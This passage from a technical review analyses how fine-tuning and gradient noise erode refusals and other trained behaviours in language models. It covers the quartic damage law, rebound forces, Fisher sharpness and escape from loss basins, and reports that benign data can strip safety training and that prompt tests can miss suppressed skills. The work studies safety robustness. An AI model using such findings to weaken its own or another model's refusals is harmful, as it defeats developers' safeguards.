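Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Another language model then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 1.24 and the LLaMA model scored 1.11.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
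|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples with gradients like those of harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
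| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

To explain these differences, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the total weight change from fine-tuning and F is an estimate of the Fisher matrix for safe answers. In full fine-tuning, the score was clearly lower for the three benign datasets at the top of the table than for the others, except the selected Alpaca examples, which did not stand out. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. They suggest either that LoRA changes which directions dominate the weights, making a Fisher matrix computed beforehand less reliable, or that curvature matters more with LoRA.

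Even in full fine-tuning, separating types of data is easier than predicting harm. Mathematics problems belong to the low-overlap group, yet training on them raised Qwen's score to 3.42, close to the 3.68 reached with the selected Alpaca examples.

None of these experiments tests whether damage grows as t⁴. The overlap score is computed from the finished weight change, so it estimates damage after the fact and can't distinguish t⁴ growth from t² growth. The Fisher measurements support the assumption that sensitivity is concentrated, but less strongly than the plots suggest, because they use 100 safe answers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

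A direct test would be to save the model at many points early in a run with a constant learning rate and measure the divergence on harmful requests at each point. Tripling the time should multiply the divergence by 81 if the law holds, and by 9 if there is an initial overlap.

Existing measurements over time don't look like quartic growth. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training. If it had grown as t⁴ over the whole run, it would have made about a four-thousandth of the increase by then. If there was a quartic phase, it ended within the first 25 steps.

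Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while training it on 5,000 Dolly examples. They trained the model on harmful data to find "danger directions", then measured how far ordinary training moved the weights along them. The weights moved quickly at first, reaching a distance of about 6 while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

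Under Springer and colleagues' mechanism, the movement should start slowly and speed up. The observed slowing is only indirect evidence against this mechanism, because danger directions need not be the directions in which the Fisher matrix is largest, and a falling learning rate could also slow the movement. But a simpler explanation that fits both studies is that the new data push on the behaviour from the first step, and the refusal rate stays high until most of the margin is gone.

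### What the quartic law assumes

Springer and colleagues assume that the original model's probabilities match the ideal answers exactly. No small change in the weights can then improve the behaviour, so the damage has no first-order term. In an appendix, they replace this assumption with the weaker condition that, for every small movement Δθ, the damage is at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus an error of order |Δθ|³.

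The weaker condition still rules out first-order improvement. If moving in some direction improved the behaviour at a steady rate, the damage would be negative, with a size proportional to |Δθ|, which exceeds a cubic error for small steps. But real models can improve. Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to zero by training it on 256 safety examples. For a model like this, the first-order term must be included again, and new data may strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

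The proof also has a gap. The proof subtracts an error of order t³ from a damage term of order t⁴. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative and guarantee nothing.

The two-weight example shows that this gap matters. If the loss stays the same but the damage is ½λ(y − κx²)², the weights that leave refusals unchanged lie on a curve instead of a straight line. The Fisher matrix at the start is the same as before, and all three of Springer and colleagues' conditions still hold. But if κ = c/(2g), training follows the curve closely. After 500 steps the damage is about 0.0001 instead of 0.03, and it grows as t⁸. It would be a coincidence for the bend in the curve to cancel the coupling's effect exactly, but it is likely to partly cancel or reinforce it, so the coupling alone doesn't determine how fast damage grows.

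All this weakens the paper's claim that the damage is structurally inevitable. That claim depends on the three conditions, and nobody has measured the third, the coupling, in these models. In the paper's own results, LLaMA with LoRA scored 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries and on mathematics, slightly below its starting score.

The assumption of no initial overlap is also doubtful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* and found that the directions in weight space that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. Sensitivity could still be concentrated in few directions, but if refusals share those directions with general skills, training on a new skill will probably push along them from the start.

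Springer and colleagues consider the coupling too expensive to compute. It depends on the product H∇L, though, which a developer can estimate without the full Hessian by computing the gradient at two nearby points. For a smooth measure b, a second-order forecast under gradient flow is

b(t) ≈ b(0) − t ∇b·∇L + ½t²(∇bᵀH∇L + ∇Lᵀ∇²b∇L).

The last term in the brackets accounts for the curvature of the behaviour, which the quartic argument leaves out. Measuring the overlap twice is an easier way to get the whole bracket. If the overlap rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and keeps rising at the same pace, b will have fallen by 0.5 after 1,000 steps.

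### Rebound and driving forces

Huang and colleagues use the kernel to explain why some behaviours are easier to reverse than others. They write the change in their alignment score S as the sum of two terms. For an answer of one token, it is

ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) (q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀ K (p − π).

Here q⁺ is the model's distribution over tokens given that its answer is aligned, and q⁻ is its distribution given that its answer is non-aligned. On the training example, π is the model's prediction and p is the target. The part with p is the driving force, and the training data determine it. The part with −π is the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state and the training prompts.

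The rebound force is easiest to see if K is the identity matrix, the training prompts are the same harmful requests, and aligned and non-aligned answers use different tokens. It is then

−S Σ(q⁺)² + (1 − S) Σ(q⁻)².

The sum Σ(q⁺)² is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words, and 0.1 if it spreads its refusals equally over ten openings. Suppose S = 0.9 and compliant answers are spread over ten openings. The rebound force is then −0.89 with one fixed refusal and −0.08 with ten, so in this simplified case the fixed refusal is about eleven times as easy to dislodge.

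S doesn't change without training, although the name "rebound" could suggest that the model returns to an earlier state on its own. The two forces are the two parts of one prediction error, and they cancel where the model already predicts the training data correctly.

To test these ideas, Huang and colleagues trained base models to answer safely, then trained them on unsafe answers. Safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. In the reverse experiment, a few steps on benign data removed most of the misaligned behaviour learned in an earlier stage. These reversals are weak evidence for a rebound force, because the second dataset opposed the first and its driving force alone would produce them.

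The experiment on narrowness is more informative. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed template to a wide mix of styles. After further training on ordinary Alpaca instructions, the models with narrower refusals lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. Ordinary instructions should exert little driving force on refusals, so the result fits the prediction. It doesn't prove the mechanism, because they could not measure the forces at this scale, and refusals learned from a single template may be weaker in other ways.

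Models relearned faster after a longer first stage for safety, misalignment and film-review sentiment. Huang and colleagues attribute this to traces of the first stage in q⁺ and q⁻, which strengthen the driving force when the model is trained on the same data again. Since the models restarted from similar scores, a forecast based on S alone would not capture the difference. A forecast based on ∇b·∇L could capture it, since that overlap depends on the current weights.

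### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a related explanation, that language models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. In their account, pretrained models resist alignment, and the more deeply a developer aligns them, the faster they return under reverse fine-tuning. The theory treats training as a form of data compression. Bach and colleagues summarise it as each dataset pulling on the model with a force proportional to the dataset's size times the change in the model's divergence from that dataset. There is far more pretraining data than alignment data, so it should pull much harder.

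This would make sense if a developer trained on both datasets together, because the larger one would dominate the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss contains only the new data. The pretraining data can then affect how the weights move only by having set their starting values, and any pull towards pretrained behaviour has to appear in the gradient of the loss on the new data. It is therefore better to treat elasticity as a description of where fine-tuned models tend to go than as an extra term in the equation.

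Bach and colleagues tested whether examples with large gradients pull an aligned model back towards its pretrained state. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on these examples left its outputs closer to the pretrained model's than training on examples with medium gradients did (a divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from the aligned model's (0.25 against 0.17). The researchers also compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, using the 1,000 coordinates that alignment had changed most. In one part of the last layer, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones, but there was no difference in the middle layers. So the outputs do move back towards pretraining, but the evidence that individual gradients point that way is weak.

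The kernel account could explain why models with equal scores relearn at different speeds, through traces that earlier training leaves in the weights. Elasticity, as a general pull towards pretraining, doesn't explain this difference.

### Flatter overall, sharper near the output

Guo and colleagues measured how the sensitivity of refusals changes with training. They computed a separate empirical Fisher matrix for each part of the network from the gradients of refusals to 100 harmful requests. Sensitivity was concentrated, as Springer and colleagues assume, with the largest eigenvalue accounting for 49% of the total of the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions.

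But safety training made refusals less sensitive overall, lowering the largest eigenvalues by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised the largest eigenvalue 11.2-fold in an output-side part of the last layer, while most middle layers became flatter still. For science questions, the largest eigenvalue in that part rose only 1.2-fold. Springer and colleagues argue that changes in the Fisher matrix during training add only constant factors and smaller corrections to their law, but an elevenfold change is a large constant factor.

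Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the final step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it fragile. But the resharpening could instead result from refusals having already weakened. If a model either refuses, with probability p, or complies, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is (1 − p) times the gradient of the margin. The empirical Fisher matrix therefore contains the factor (1 − p)². Raising p from 50% to 95% shrinks this factor a hundredfold, even if the margin responds to the weights exactly as before, and a later fall from 95% to 83% makes it grow about elevenfold.

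This factor is the same for every layer, so it can't explain why the last layer sharpened while the middle ones flattened. A separate experiment also points to the last layer. Guo and colleagues copied that layer's activity from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, and restored 96.9% of the refusal margin.

Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough in a model fine-tuned on 5,000. This matches the fast relearning that Huang and colleagues found. A first-order push can explain it if the gradient of the margin is still large after the model stops refusing.

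LoRA delayed the rise in attack success rate. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%. A steady push in fewer directions would produce this pattern, because even a small push can use up the margin over a longer run.

### How much is left for noise

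Gradient flow, or its equivalent for Adam, can account for most of these findings. It explains why some datasets do more damage than others, and why refusals can hold for a while and then fail quickly. It is also consistent with easy reversal and faster relearning.

Noise is an especially poor explanation for the collapses after 100 examples. Over 25 steps, the push grows to 25 times its one-step size, while independent noise grows only fivefold, so noise could match the push only if its per-step standard deviation along ∇b were at least five times the overlap. Even this calculation overstates the effect of noise, because Guo and colleagues made five passes over the same 100 examples, and with shuffled batches most of the noise would have cancelled in each pass.

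Gradient flow gives the same result for all runs that start from the same weights and use the same data. Some of the spread between seeds that Cao and colleagues measured may come from the order of the batches. Noise could also determine the outcome where the average push is close to zero, as it may be for LLaMA with LoRA on dialogue summaries.

A developer can test whether the drop in refusals depends on minibatch noise by repeating the run with the whole dataset in every batch, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps. This takes little compute with a dataset of 100 examples. If the refusal rate falls as far as it does on average with small batches, the drop doesn't depend on noise. The comparison is cleanest with SGD, because with Adam a larger batch can also strengthen the push from the new data.

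## Estimating the slow damage done by gradient noise

Gradient noise can weaken a behaviour over a long training run even when the average gradient does not affect it, and this happens much faster in some directions in weight space than in others.

### Curved and flat directions

Near a minimum, the average gradient along a direction with curvature λ is λx, where x is the distance from the centre. If the gradient noise along that direction has a constant standard deviation σ, the SDE is

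dx = −λx dt + √η σ dW.

Applying Itô's formula to x² gives an equation for the variance v across many runs that start at the centre:

dv/dt = −2λv + ησ².

The slope removes variance at the rate 2λv, and noise adds it at the rate ησ². Since n steps last ηn units of time, the solution is

v(n) = (ησ²/2λ)(1 − e^(−2ηλn)).

In a curved direction, the variance settles at ησ²/(2λ) after about 1/(ηλ) steps. In a flat direction λ is close to zero, nothing pulls the weight back, and the variance keeps growing as η²σ²n. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, the typical distances from the centre are:

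| Curvature | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Whether a direction counts as flat therefore depends on the length of the run. After n steps, directions with curvature well below 1/(ηn) still behave as if they were perfectly flat.

For many flat directions at once, the earlier estimate of slow damage becomes

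½η²n tr(FΣ).

The trace is the mean squared dot product between the gradient of an answer's log-probability and the noise in a minibatch gradient, so the developer can estimate it by sampling, without building either matrix. If this mean is 1 and η is 0.001, the damage is 0.005 after 10,000 steps and 0.5 after a million. The estimate is too high in directions where the loss curves upwards enough to pull the weights back.

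### Fifty runs from one point

The table uses the same noise variance in every direction. Ignashin and colleagues instead take it to be roughly γλ, with the same constant γ everywhere. The settled variance is then ηγ/2 in every curved direction, though flatter directions take longer to reach it. In the two-weight valley, this assumption reduced wandering along the floor a hundredfold, which cuts the resulting damage by a factor of 10,000. A forecast of slow damage should therefore use noise measured along the directions that affect the behaviour, because an average over all directions could be far too high.

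The test of the settled variance used a language model with 6.6 million parameters, a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. At a learning rate of 0.001, the variance across the 50 runs levelled off with a time constant of about 10 steps, as the formula predicts for curvatures near 50. The final level rose roughly in proportion to the learning rate. At 0.01, the standard SDE's prediction was about 23% too low because of the finite-step error discussed earlier. The level barely depended on curvature, but this is a weak test because all 20 curvatures lay between 46.5 and 55.8.

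The same model could not be used to study flat directions, because its starting point was not a true minimum. The loss curved downwards in some directions, and along those the average gradient itself drives runs apart. The evidence on flat directions comes from two models for which Ignashin and colleagues could compute the whole Hessian, an image classifier with 386 weights and a character-level language model with 960. In both, the variance kept growing along nearly flat directions and levelled off along steep ones.

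They also compared independent batches with shuffled data on the image classifier. Shuffling greatly reduced the variance between runs, as expected, but barely changed their average path. For shuffled data, ½η²n tr(FΣ) is therefore an upper estimate.

### Motion along equally good solutions

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the solutions with the lowest loss often form a connected surface. Moving the weights along this surface doesn't change the training loss, but it can change the model's answers to other inputs. Gradient noise moves the weights randomly along the surface and can also push them in a consistent direction.

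Take the loss ½h(y)x². Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, and h(y) is the curvature across the valley at position y. The gradient along y is ½h′(y)x², which is zero on the valley floor but has the same sign on both sides of it. Noise keeps x² at an average of ησ²/(2h), so each step moves y by about

−η²σ²h′/(4h).

The weights drift towards where the valley's walls are less steep. The same effect lowers the sharpness at the edge of stability, where regular swings drive it instead of noise. With η = 0.01, σ = 0.25 and h′ = h, the weights drift only 0.016 in 10,000 steps and take 640,000 steps to drift a distance of 1. Halving the learning rate quadruples that time.

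In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) described this motion for networks trained with a squared loss and fresh random label noise at every step. In one experiment, they trained a model to recover a matrix from a limited number of measurements. The training error soon fell to zero with or without label noise. The test error stayed high without label noise but also fell to zero when the noise was added, on a timescale proportional to 1/η².

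Their analysis holds for about η^(−1.6) steps, and the distance drifted in that time goes to zero as η does. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended it to 1/η² steps and to any noise covariance. They treat motion perpendicular to the surface of solutions as so fast that only its average effect matters, which leaves an SDE for the position along the surface. In this SDE, noise along the surface causes random motion, and noise perpendicular to it causes drift. With label noise, the covariance is proportional to the Hessian at every solution, so the random term vanishes and the drift lowers the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures.

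The wandering makes runs differ, but the drift moves all runs in the same direction, which changes the average behaviour. The theory doesn't imply that solutions with lower curvature on new data preserve an old refusal better or worse. A developer would have to measure that for each behaviour.

Adam has the same two stages. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) derives a slow SDE in which the weights reach the surface in roughly 1/η steps and then move along it for 1/η² steps. With label noise, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Entries of 4 and 0 have the same sum as entries of 2 and 2, but their square roots add up to 2 instead of 2.8, so Adam tends to concentrate the curvature in fewer weights. Adam and SGD can therefore end up at different solutions, and an old behaviour may survive at one but not the other.

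Some movement along the surface is harmless. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the outputs unchanged. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that noise moves the weights along such directions towards a point where the noise in the layers balances. The Fisher matrix is zero along these directions, so the total distance the weights have moved can overstate the damage.

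The 1/η² rule also has an exception. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied small linear networks after they had learned a task and any consistent drift had stopped. If the noise at the solutions has a component along the surface they form, the rate of diffusion is proportional to η². If it has none, the weights diffuse along the surface only because they also fluctuate off it. The rate is then proportional to η³, so halving the learning rate multiplies the time the weights take to diffuse a given distance by eight.

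In these networks, parts of the input that were irrelevant to the task still caused the representations of the relevant parts to drift, and the drift was faster when the irrelevant parts varied more. Under one of the learning rules, the weight update in a trained network is proportional to the product of an input's relevant and irrelevant parts, so an input changes the weights only if it contains both. If this carries over to language models, varied fine-tuning data could erode old representations faster than uniform data, even when the model has learned to ignore the variation.

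### When the noise disappears

All these estimates assume that the noise persists, but it can vanish if the model fits every training example exactly. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed this case for linear models with a squared loss. The gradient for one example is its prediction error times its input. If every error is zero, every example's gradient is zero, so the choice of batch adds no noise.

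As the weights approach an exact fit, the noise shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. In one dimension, with δ as that distance, the SDE resembles

dδ = −δ dt + √η δ dW.

Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien proved that, for a small enough learning rate, the weights converge with probability 1 to the exact solution nearest their starting point. Gradient flow ends at the same point, so for this kind of model noise has no lasting effect on any behaviour, and what survives depends only on the push.

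If no exact fit exists, the errors can't all be zero, so the noise never vanishes. The weights keep fluctuating around the best solution, with variance of about ηs²/2 in each direction, where s² is the minimum loss. In the long run, their distribution also develops heavy tails, because the noise grows with distance from the solution.

Ziyin and colleagues argue that exact fits are irrelevant for large language models because the available text far exceeds what a model can memorise. This holds for pretraining, but a model with billions of weights can nearly memorise 100 fine-tuning examples over several epochs. Gradient noise should then fade late in the run, and so should the slow damage it causes. In a single pass over varied text, the noise continues because the next word is never fully predictable.

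### A grammar with deleted rules

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test of slow erosion in language models. They used an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a hidden tree generates each sequence of 16 tokens. The symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, and each of those expands into another pair, through four levels. In the main experiment, each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has six possible expansions that work like synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so a program can recover the tree from the tokens.

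Luo and colleagues trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. This second phase included no new rules, no examples from the old data and no explicit penalty for using a deleted rule. Each batch was freshly generated and partly unpredictable, so the gradient noise could not vanish.

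Two probes tracked the deleted rules. A generation probe sampled 8,192 sequences from the model and counted how often each level of the tree used a deleted rule. A representation probe took a sequence built from kept rules, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym, and measured how similar the model's internal activity was before and after the replacement. A similarity near 1 means the model still treats the two expansions as equivalent.

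The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell quickly from half to almost zero, starting with the rules nearest the tokens and reaching the top of the tree last. The similarity stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before falling. During that time, the model could still read deleted rules in a prompt and use them to predict a continuation made of kept rules. That ability declined at about the same time as the similarity.

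To find the causes, Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The curves for the outputs coincided when plotted against ηn, and those for the representations coincided when plotted against η²n. Raising the learning rate tenfold therefore made the model stop using deleted rules about ten times sooner and lose its representations of them about a hundred times sooner.

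Adam should produce this result if the push changes the outputs and noise changes the representations. Late in the runs, the distance from the starting weights also grew roughly as √n, as expected from noise.

In a second test, Luo and colleagues dropped a wrong token from the loss once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one, so that training stopped lowering the probability of tokens the model had already suppressed. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. The representations still decayed along the same curve as before, so continued suppression of the outputs did not cause their decay.

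The experiments give good evidence that noise caused the slow loss, but they don't show whether the weights wandered at random or drifted in a consistent direction. Both kinds of motion take about 1/η² steps. The √n growth suggests wandering, but it describes the total distance over millions of weights, so a small drift in the few directions that carry the representations could go unnoticed. Averaging the displacements from many runs started at the same weights would separate the two, because random displacements would largely cancel and a consistent drift would remain.

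### Weight decay and a pull towards the starting weights

A developer can slow the erosion by pulling the weights back towards their starting values θ₀. Luo and colleagues added such a pull to each Adam step:

θ ← θ + ηρ(θ₀ − θ),

where ρ sets its strength. The outputs changed as quickly as before, because suppressing the deleted rules required only a small movement. Over longer times, the pull limited how far the weights could wander. A weak pull delayed the loss of representations, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run.

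The variance formula explains why this works. The pull acts like a curvature of ρ in every direction, so no direction is flat any more. If Adam's noise moves a weight by η per step, its variance settles at about η/(2ρ). With η = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, the weight stays about 0.02 from its starting value. Without the pull, it would wander about 0.1 in a million steps. A developer can rely on this only in their own further training.

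Weight decay does the opposite, since it pulls the weights towards zero and therefore away from θ₀. When Luo and colleagues made it strong enough, the representations disappeared after about 1/(ηρ) steps, sooner than noise alone would have destroyed them. Because the pull is steady, the time this takes scales as 1/η, and at low learning rates weight decay may be a greater danger than noise. Even so, at η = 0.00001 and ρ = 0.1, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by only 1% in 10,000 steps.

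### From the grammar to natural language and code

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter transformer trained on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone, and it stopped writing French long before step 100. To measure its grasp of French, they compared its internal activity on real French sentences and on the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests the model had begun to lose the structure of the language. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned on French alone, and when they used a model trained on English and Turkish.

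The replication shows that outputs change before representations in natural language too, but it is weaker evidence that noise causes the later change. All these runs used one learning rate, 0.00006, so they can't show whether the time to change scales as 1/η or 1/η². After 100 steps under Adam, noise would move a weight by about 0.0006, while a consistent gradient could move it ten times as far. The average gradient of the English text may have begun to overwrite French.

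The largest models in the study were the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned them for 30,000 steps on Python files rewritten to follow one convention, either for indentation or for inserting values into text. They found a similar separation only in limited cases.

### Suppressed and not erased

Between the two timescales, a model no longer shows a behaviour but keeps most of what it needs to produce it. Luo and colleagues tested how easily the behaviour returns by retraining models on the original grammar after different amounts of fine-tuning. Models retrained before the slow loss began relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. Models retrained after it kept this advantage only at the top level. The comparison used only one random seed, but the bilingual models behaved similarly.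 Those trained on English for 100 steps relearned French almost immediately, while those trained for 1,000 steps or more took almost as long as a model that had never been trained on French.

Relearning also slowed before the representations changed, because continued training kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules and retraining had to reverse this first. Slower relearning therefore does not prove that the underlying representations are gone.

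Prompting was much less effective than retraining at restoring the deleted rules. When Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence containing those rules, it interpreted them correctly but almost always continued with kept rules. A developer who tests for a suppressed behaviour only with prompts could therefore conclude that it is gone, even though a short fine-tuning run would restore it. The behaviour could be a dangerous skill that the developer trained the model not to use, or a refusal that a later user trained away. Guo and colleagues similarly found that ten safety examples could restore refusals.

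Noise is unlikely to erase such a behaviour during an ordinary fine-tuning run. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam's noise moves a weight by about 0.001 in 10,000 steps. If erasure took 100,000 steps at 0.0001, the learning rate Luo and colleagues mostly used, it would take 10 million at 0.00001. The average gradient could still destroy the representations much sooner.

That risk is greater when the new data conflict with the old, but the main experiment only narrowed the range of data. In another test, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones. The model first lost much of its ability to distinguish symbols at the affected levels of the new grammar, then slowly learned to distinguish them. Their measure used the new rules, so it doesn't show whether the old representations survived. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the two timescales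 may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers.

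## Estimating sudden loss by escape from a basin

Noise can also remove a behaviour all at once, if an unlucky series of batches pushes the weights over a barrier in the loss and into another basin. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle subject to thermal noise takes to escape a basin, and his formula applies directly to an SDE with constant noise.

### Kramers' formula

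Take a single weight x in a valley with its minimum at a and the top of the barrier at b. The barrier's height is ΔL = L(b) − L(a). With constant noise, the SDE is

dx = −L′(x) dt + √(2D) dW,

where D = ησ²/2 is the noise temperature. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, give a short derivation of Kramers' result. It assumes that D is much smaller than ΔL, so that runs settle into a steady distribution long before they escape. The density p(x) is then proportional to e^(−L(x)/D). Near the minimum, where the curvature is hₐ, this is a bell curve, and the total probability of being in the valley is about p(a)√(2πD/hₐ).

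Let J be the rate at which probability flows over the barrier. It combines the drift, −L′p, with the diffusion, −Dp′:

J = −D e^(−L/D) · d/dx(e^(L/D) p).

In a steady flow J is the same at every point. Integrating from a to a point beyond the barrier, where p is practically zero, gives

J ∫ e^(L/D) dx = D e^(L(a)/D) p(a).

Nearly all of the integral comes from the top of the barrier, where the curvature is −|h_b|, so it is about e^(L(b)/D) √(2πD/|h_b|). Dividing J by the probability of being in the valley gives the escape rate, and the inverse of that rate is the mean waiting time:

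τ = 2π/√(hₐ|h_b|) · e^(ΔL/D).

With a barrier of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.01, the exponential factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Doubling the temperature reduces it to e^5, or about 150. If both curvatures have size 1 and η = 0.01, halving the batch size doubles the temperature and cuts the mean wait from 14 million steps to 93,000. The chance of escape is the same at every step, so a run that has stayed in the basin for 50,000 steps is no closer to escaping than a new one. About 10% of runs would escape within 10,000 steps at the higher temperature, and fewer than 0.1% at the lower one.

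Because of this sensitivity, a 20% error in the barrier height changes an exponent of 10 by 2 and the predicted waiting time by a factor of about 7. With the noise from earlier examples (σ = 0.25 and η = 0.01), the temperature is only 0.0003 and the exponent for a barrier of 0.1 is 320, so in practice no run would cross it.

The learning rate also sets the temperature. In *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, Shi, Su and Jordan (2020) proved that, when noise is equally strong in all directions and the loss has several valleys, the SDE approaches its long-run distribution at a rate proportional to e^(−2H/η), where H depends only on the shape of the loss. If the loss curves upwards everywhere, the rate per unit of time doesn't depend on η. A developer can therefore look for barriers by halving the learning rate. If 2H/η starts at 5, halving η multiplies the number of steps before escape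 by about 300, compared with 2 for a steady push and 4 for random wandering.

Kramers' formula works well in simple simulations. Farid simulated 400 particles at each of several noise levels in the double well L = (x² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1 separated by a barrier of 0.25. The escape rates implied a barrier of 0.23. The formula becomes exact only as the noise goes to zero, as *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) points out.

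### How SGD noise changes the exponent

SGD's noise is not constant. Xie and colleagues take its covariance to be the Hessian divided by the batch size B, so the temperature along a direction with curvature h is ηh/(2B). Their waiting time is

τ = (2π/|h_b|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/hₐ + (1 − s)/|h_b|)],

where hₐ and h_b are now the curvatures along the escape direction. The number s, between 0 and 1, depends on the path and sets how much weight each curvature gets.

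With B = 10, η = 0.01, curvatures of size 10 and a barrier of 0.05, the exponent is 10. Doubling the batch size, halving the learning rate or halving both curvatures raises it to 20. In Kramers' formula, which assumes constant noise, curvature affects only the factor in front of the exponential, so under SGD the weights stay in flat valleys much longer than that formula predicts.

In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) model gradient noise as growing with the loss, whereas the noise in Xie and colleagues' model depends on the curvature but not on the loss. With a squared loss, each example's gradient is its prediction error times the gradient of the model's output, so larger errors produce more noise. Mori and colleagues estimate the noise covariance near a minimum as 2L(θ)H/B, where H is the Hessian at the minimum. The noise therefore increases as the weights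 move up towards the barrier, which helps them cross it.

To calculate the escape rate, Mori and colleagues use a clock that runs faster where the loss is higher. On this clock the noise is constant and log L takes the place of L, so the barrier becomes log(L_b/Lₐ), where Lₐ and L_b are the losses at the minimum and at the top of the barrier. The escape rate is then about

(√(hₐ|h_b|)/2π) · (L_b/Lₐ)^−(B/(ηhₐ) + 1 − n/2),

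where n is the number of strongly curved directions.

This is a power law in the ratio of the losses, but it still depends exponentially on B/η. The two theories therefore largely agree about batch size and learning rate and disagree about the barrier. With the values above and n = 2, they give these exponents for the waiting time:

| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the barrier | Xie and colleagues | Mori and colleagues |
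|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 | 69 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 10 | infinite |

The last row corresponds to a model that has fitted its data exactly. It has no gradient noise, so it can't escape, and only the power law reflects this. The power law is therefore more plausible for a small fine-tuning set that the model nearly memorises. Language models use cross-entropy rather than a squared loss, but Mori and colleagues report that noise also grows roughly in proportion to the loss with cross-entropy.

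*Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) derives another power law from noise that varies with the weights. None of these formulas applies if the noise is heavy-tailed.

### Tests on small networks

Xie and colleagues trained networks with two layers of ten units on four small datasets and timed 100 escapes at each setting. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with batch size, learning rate and curvature as their formula predicts. But these three quantities enter the power law's exponent in almost the same way, so the results don't favour their formula over the power law, or the reverse.

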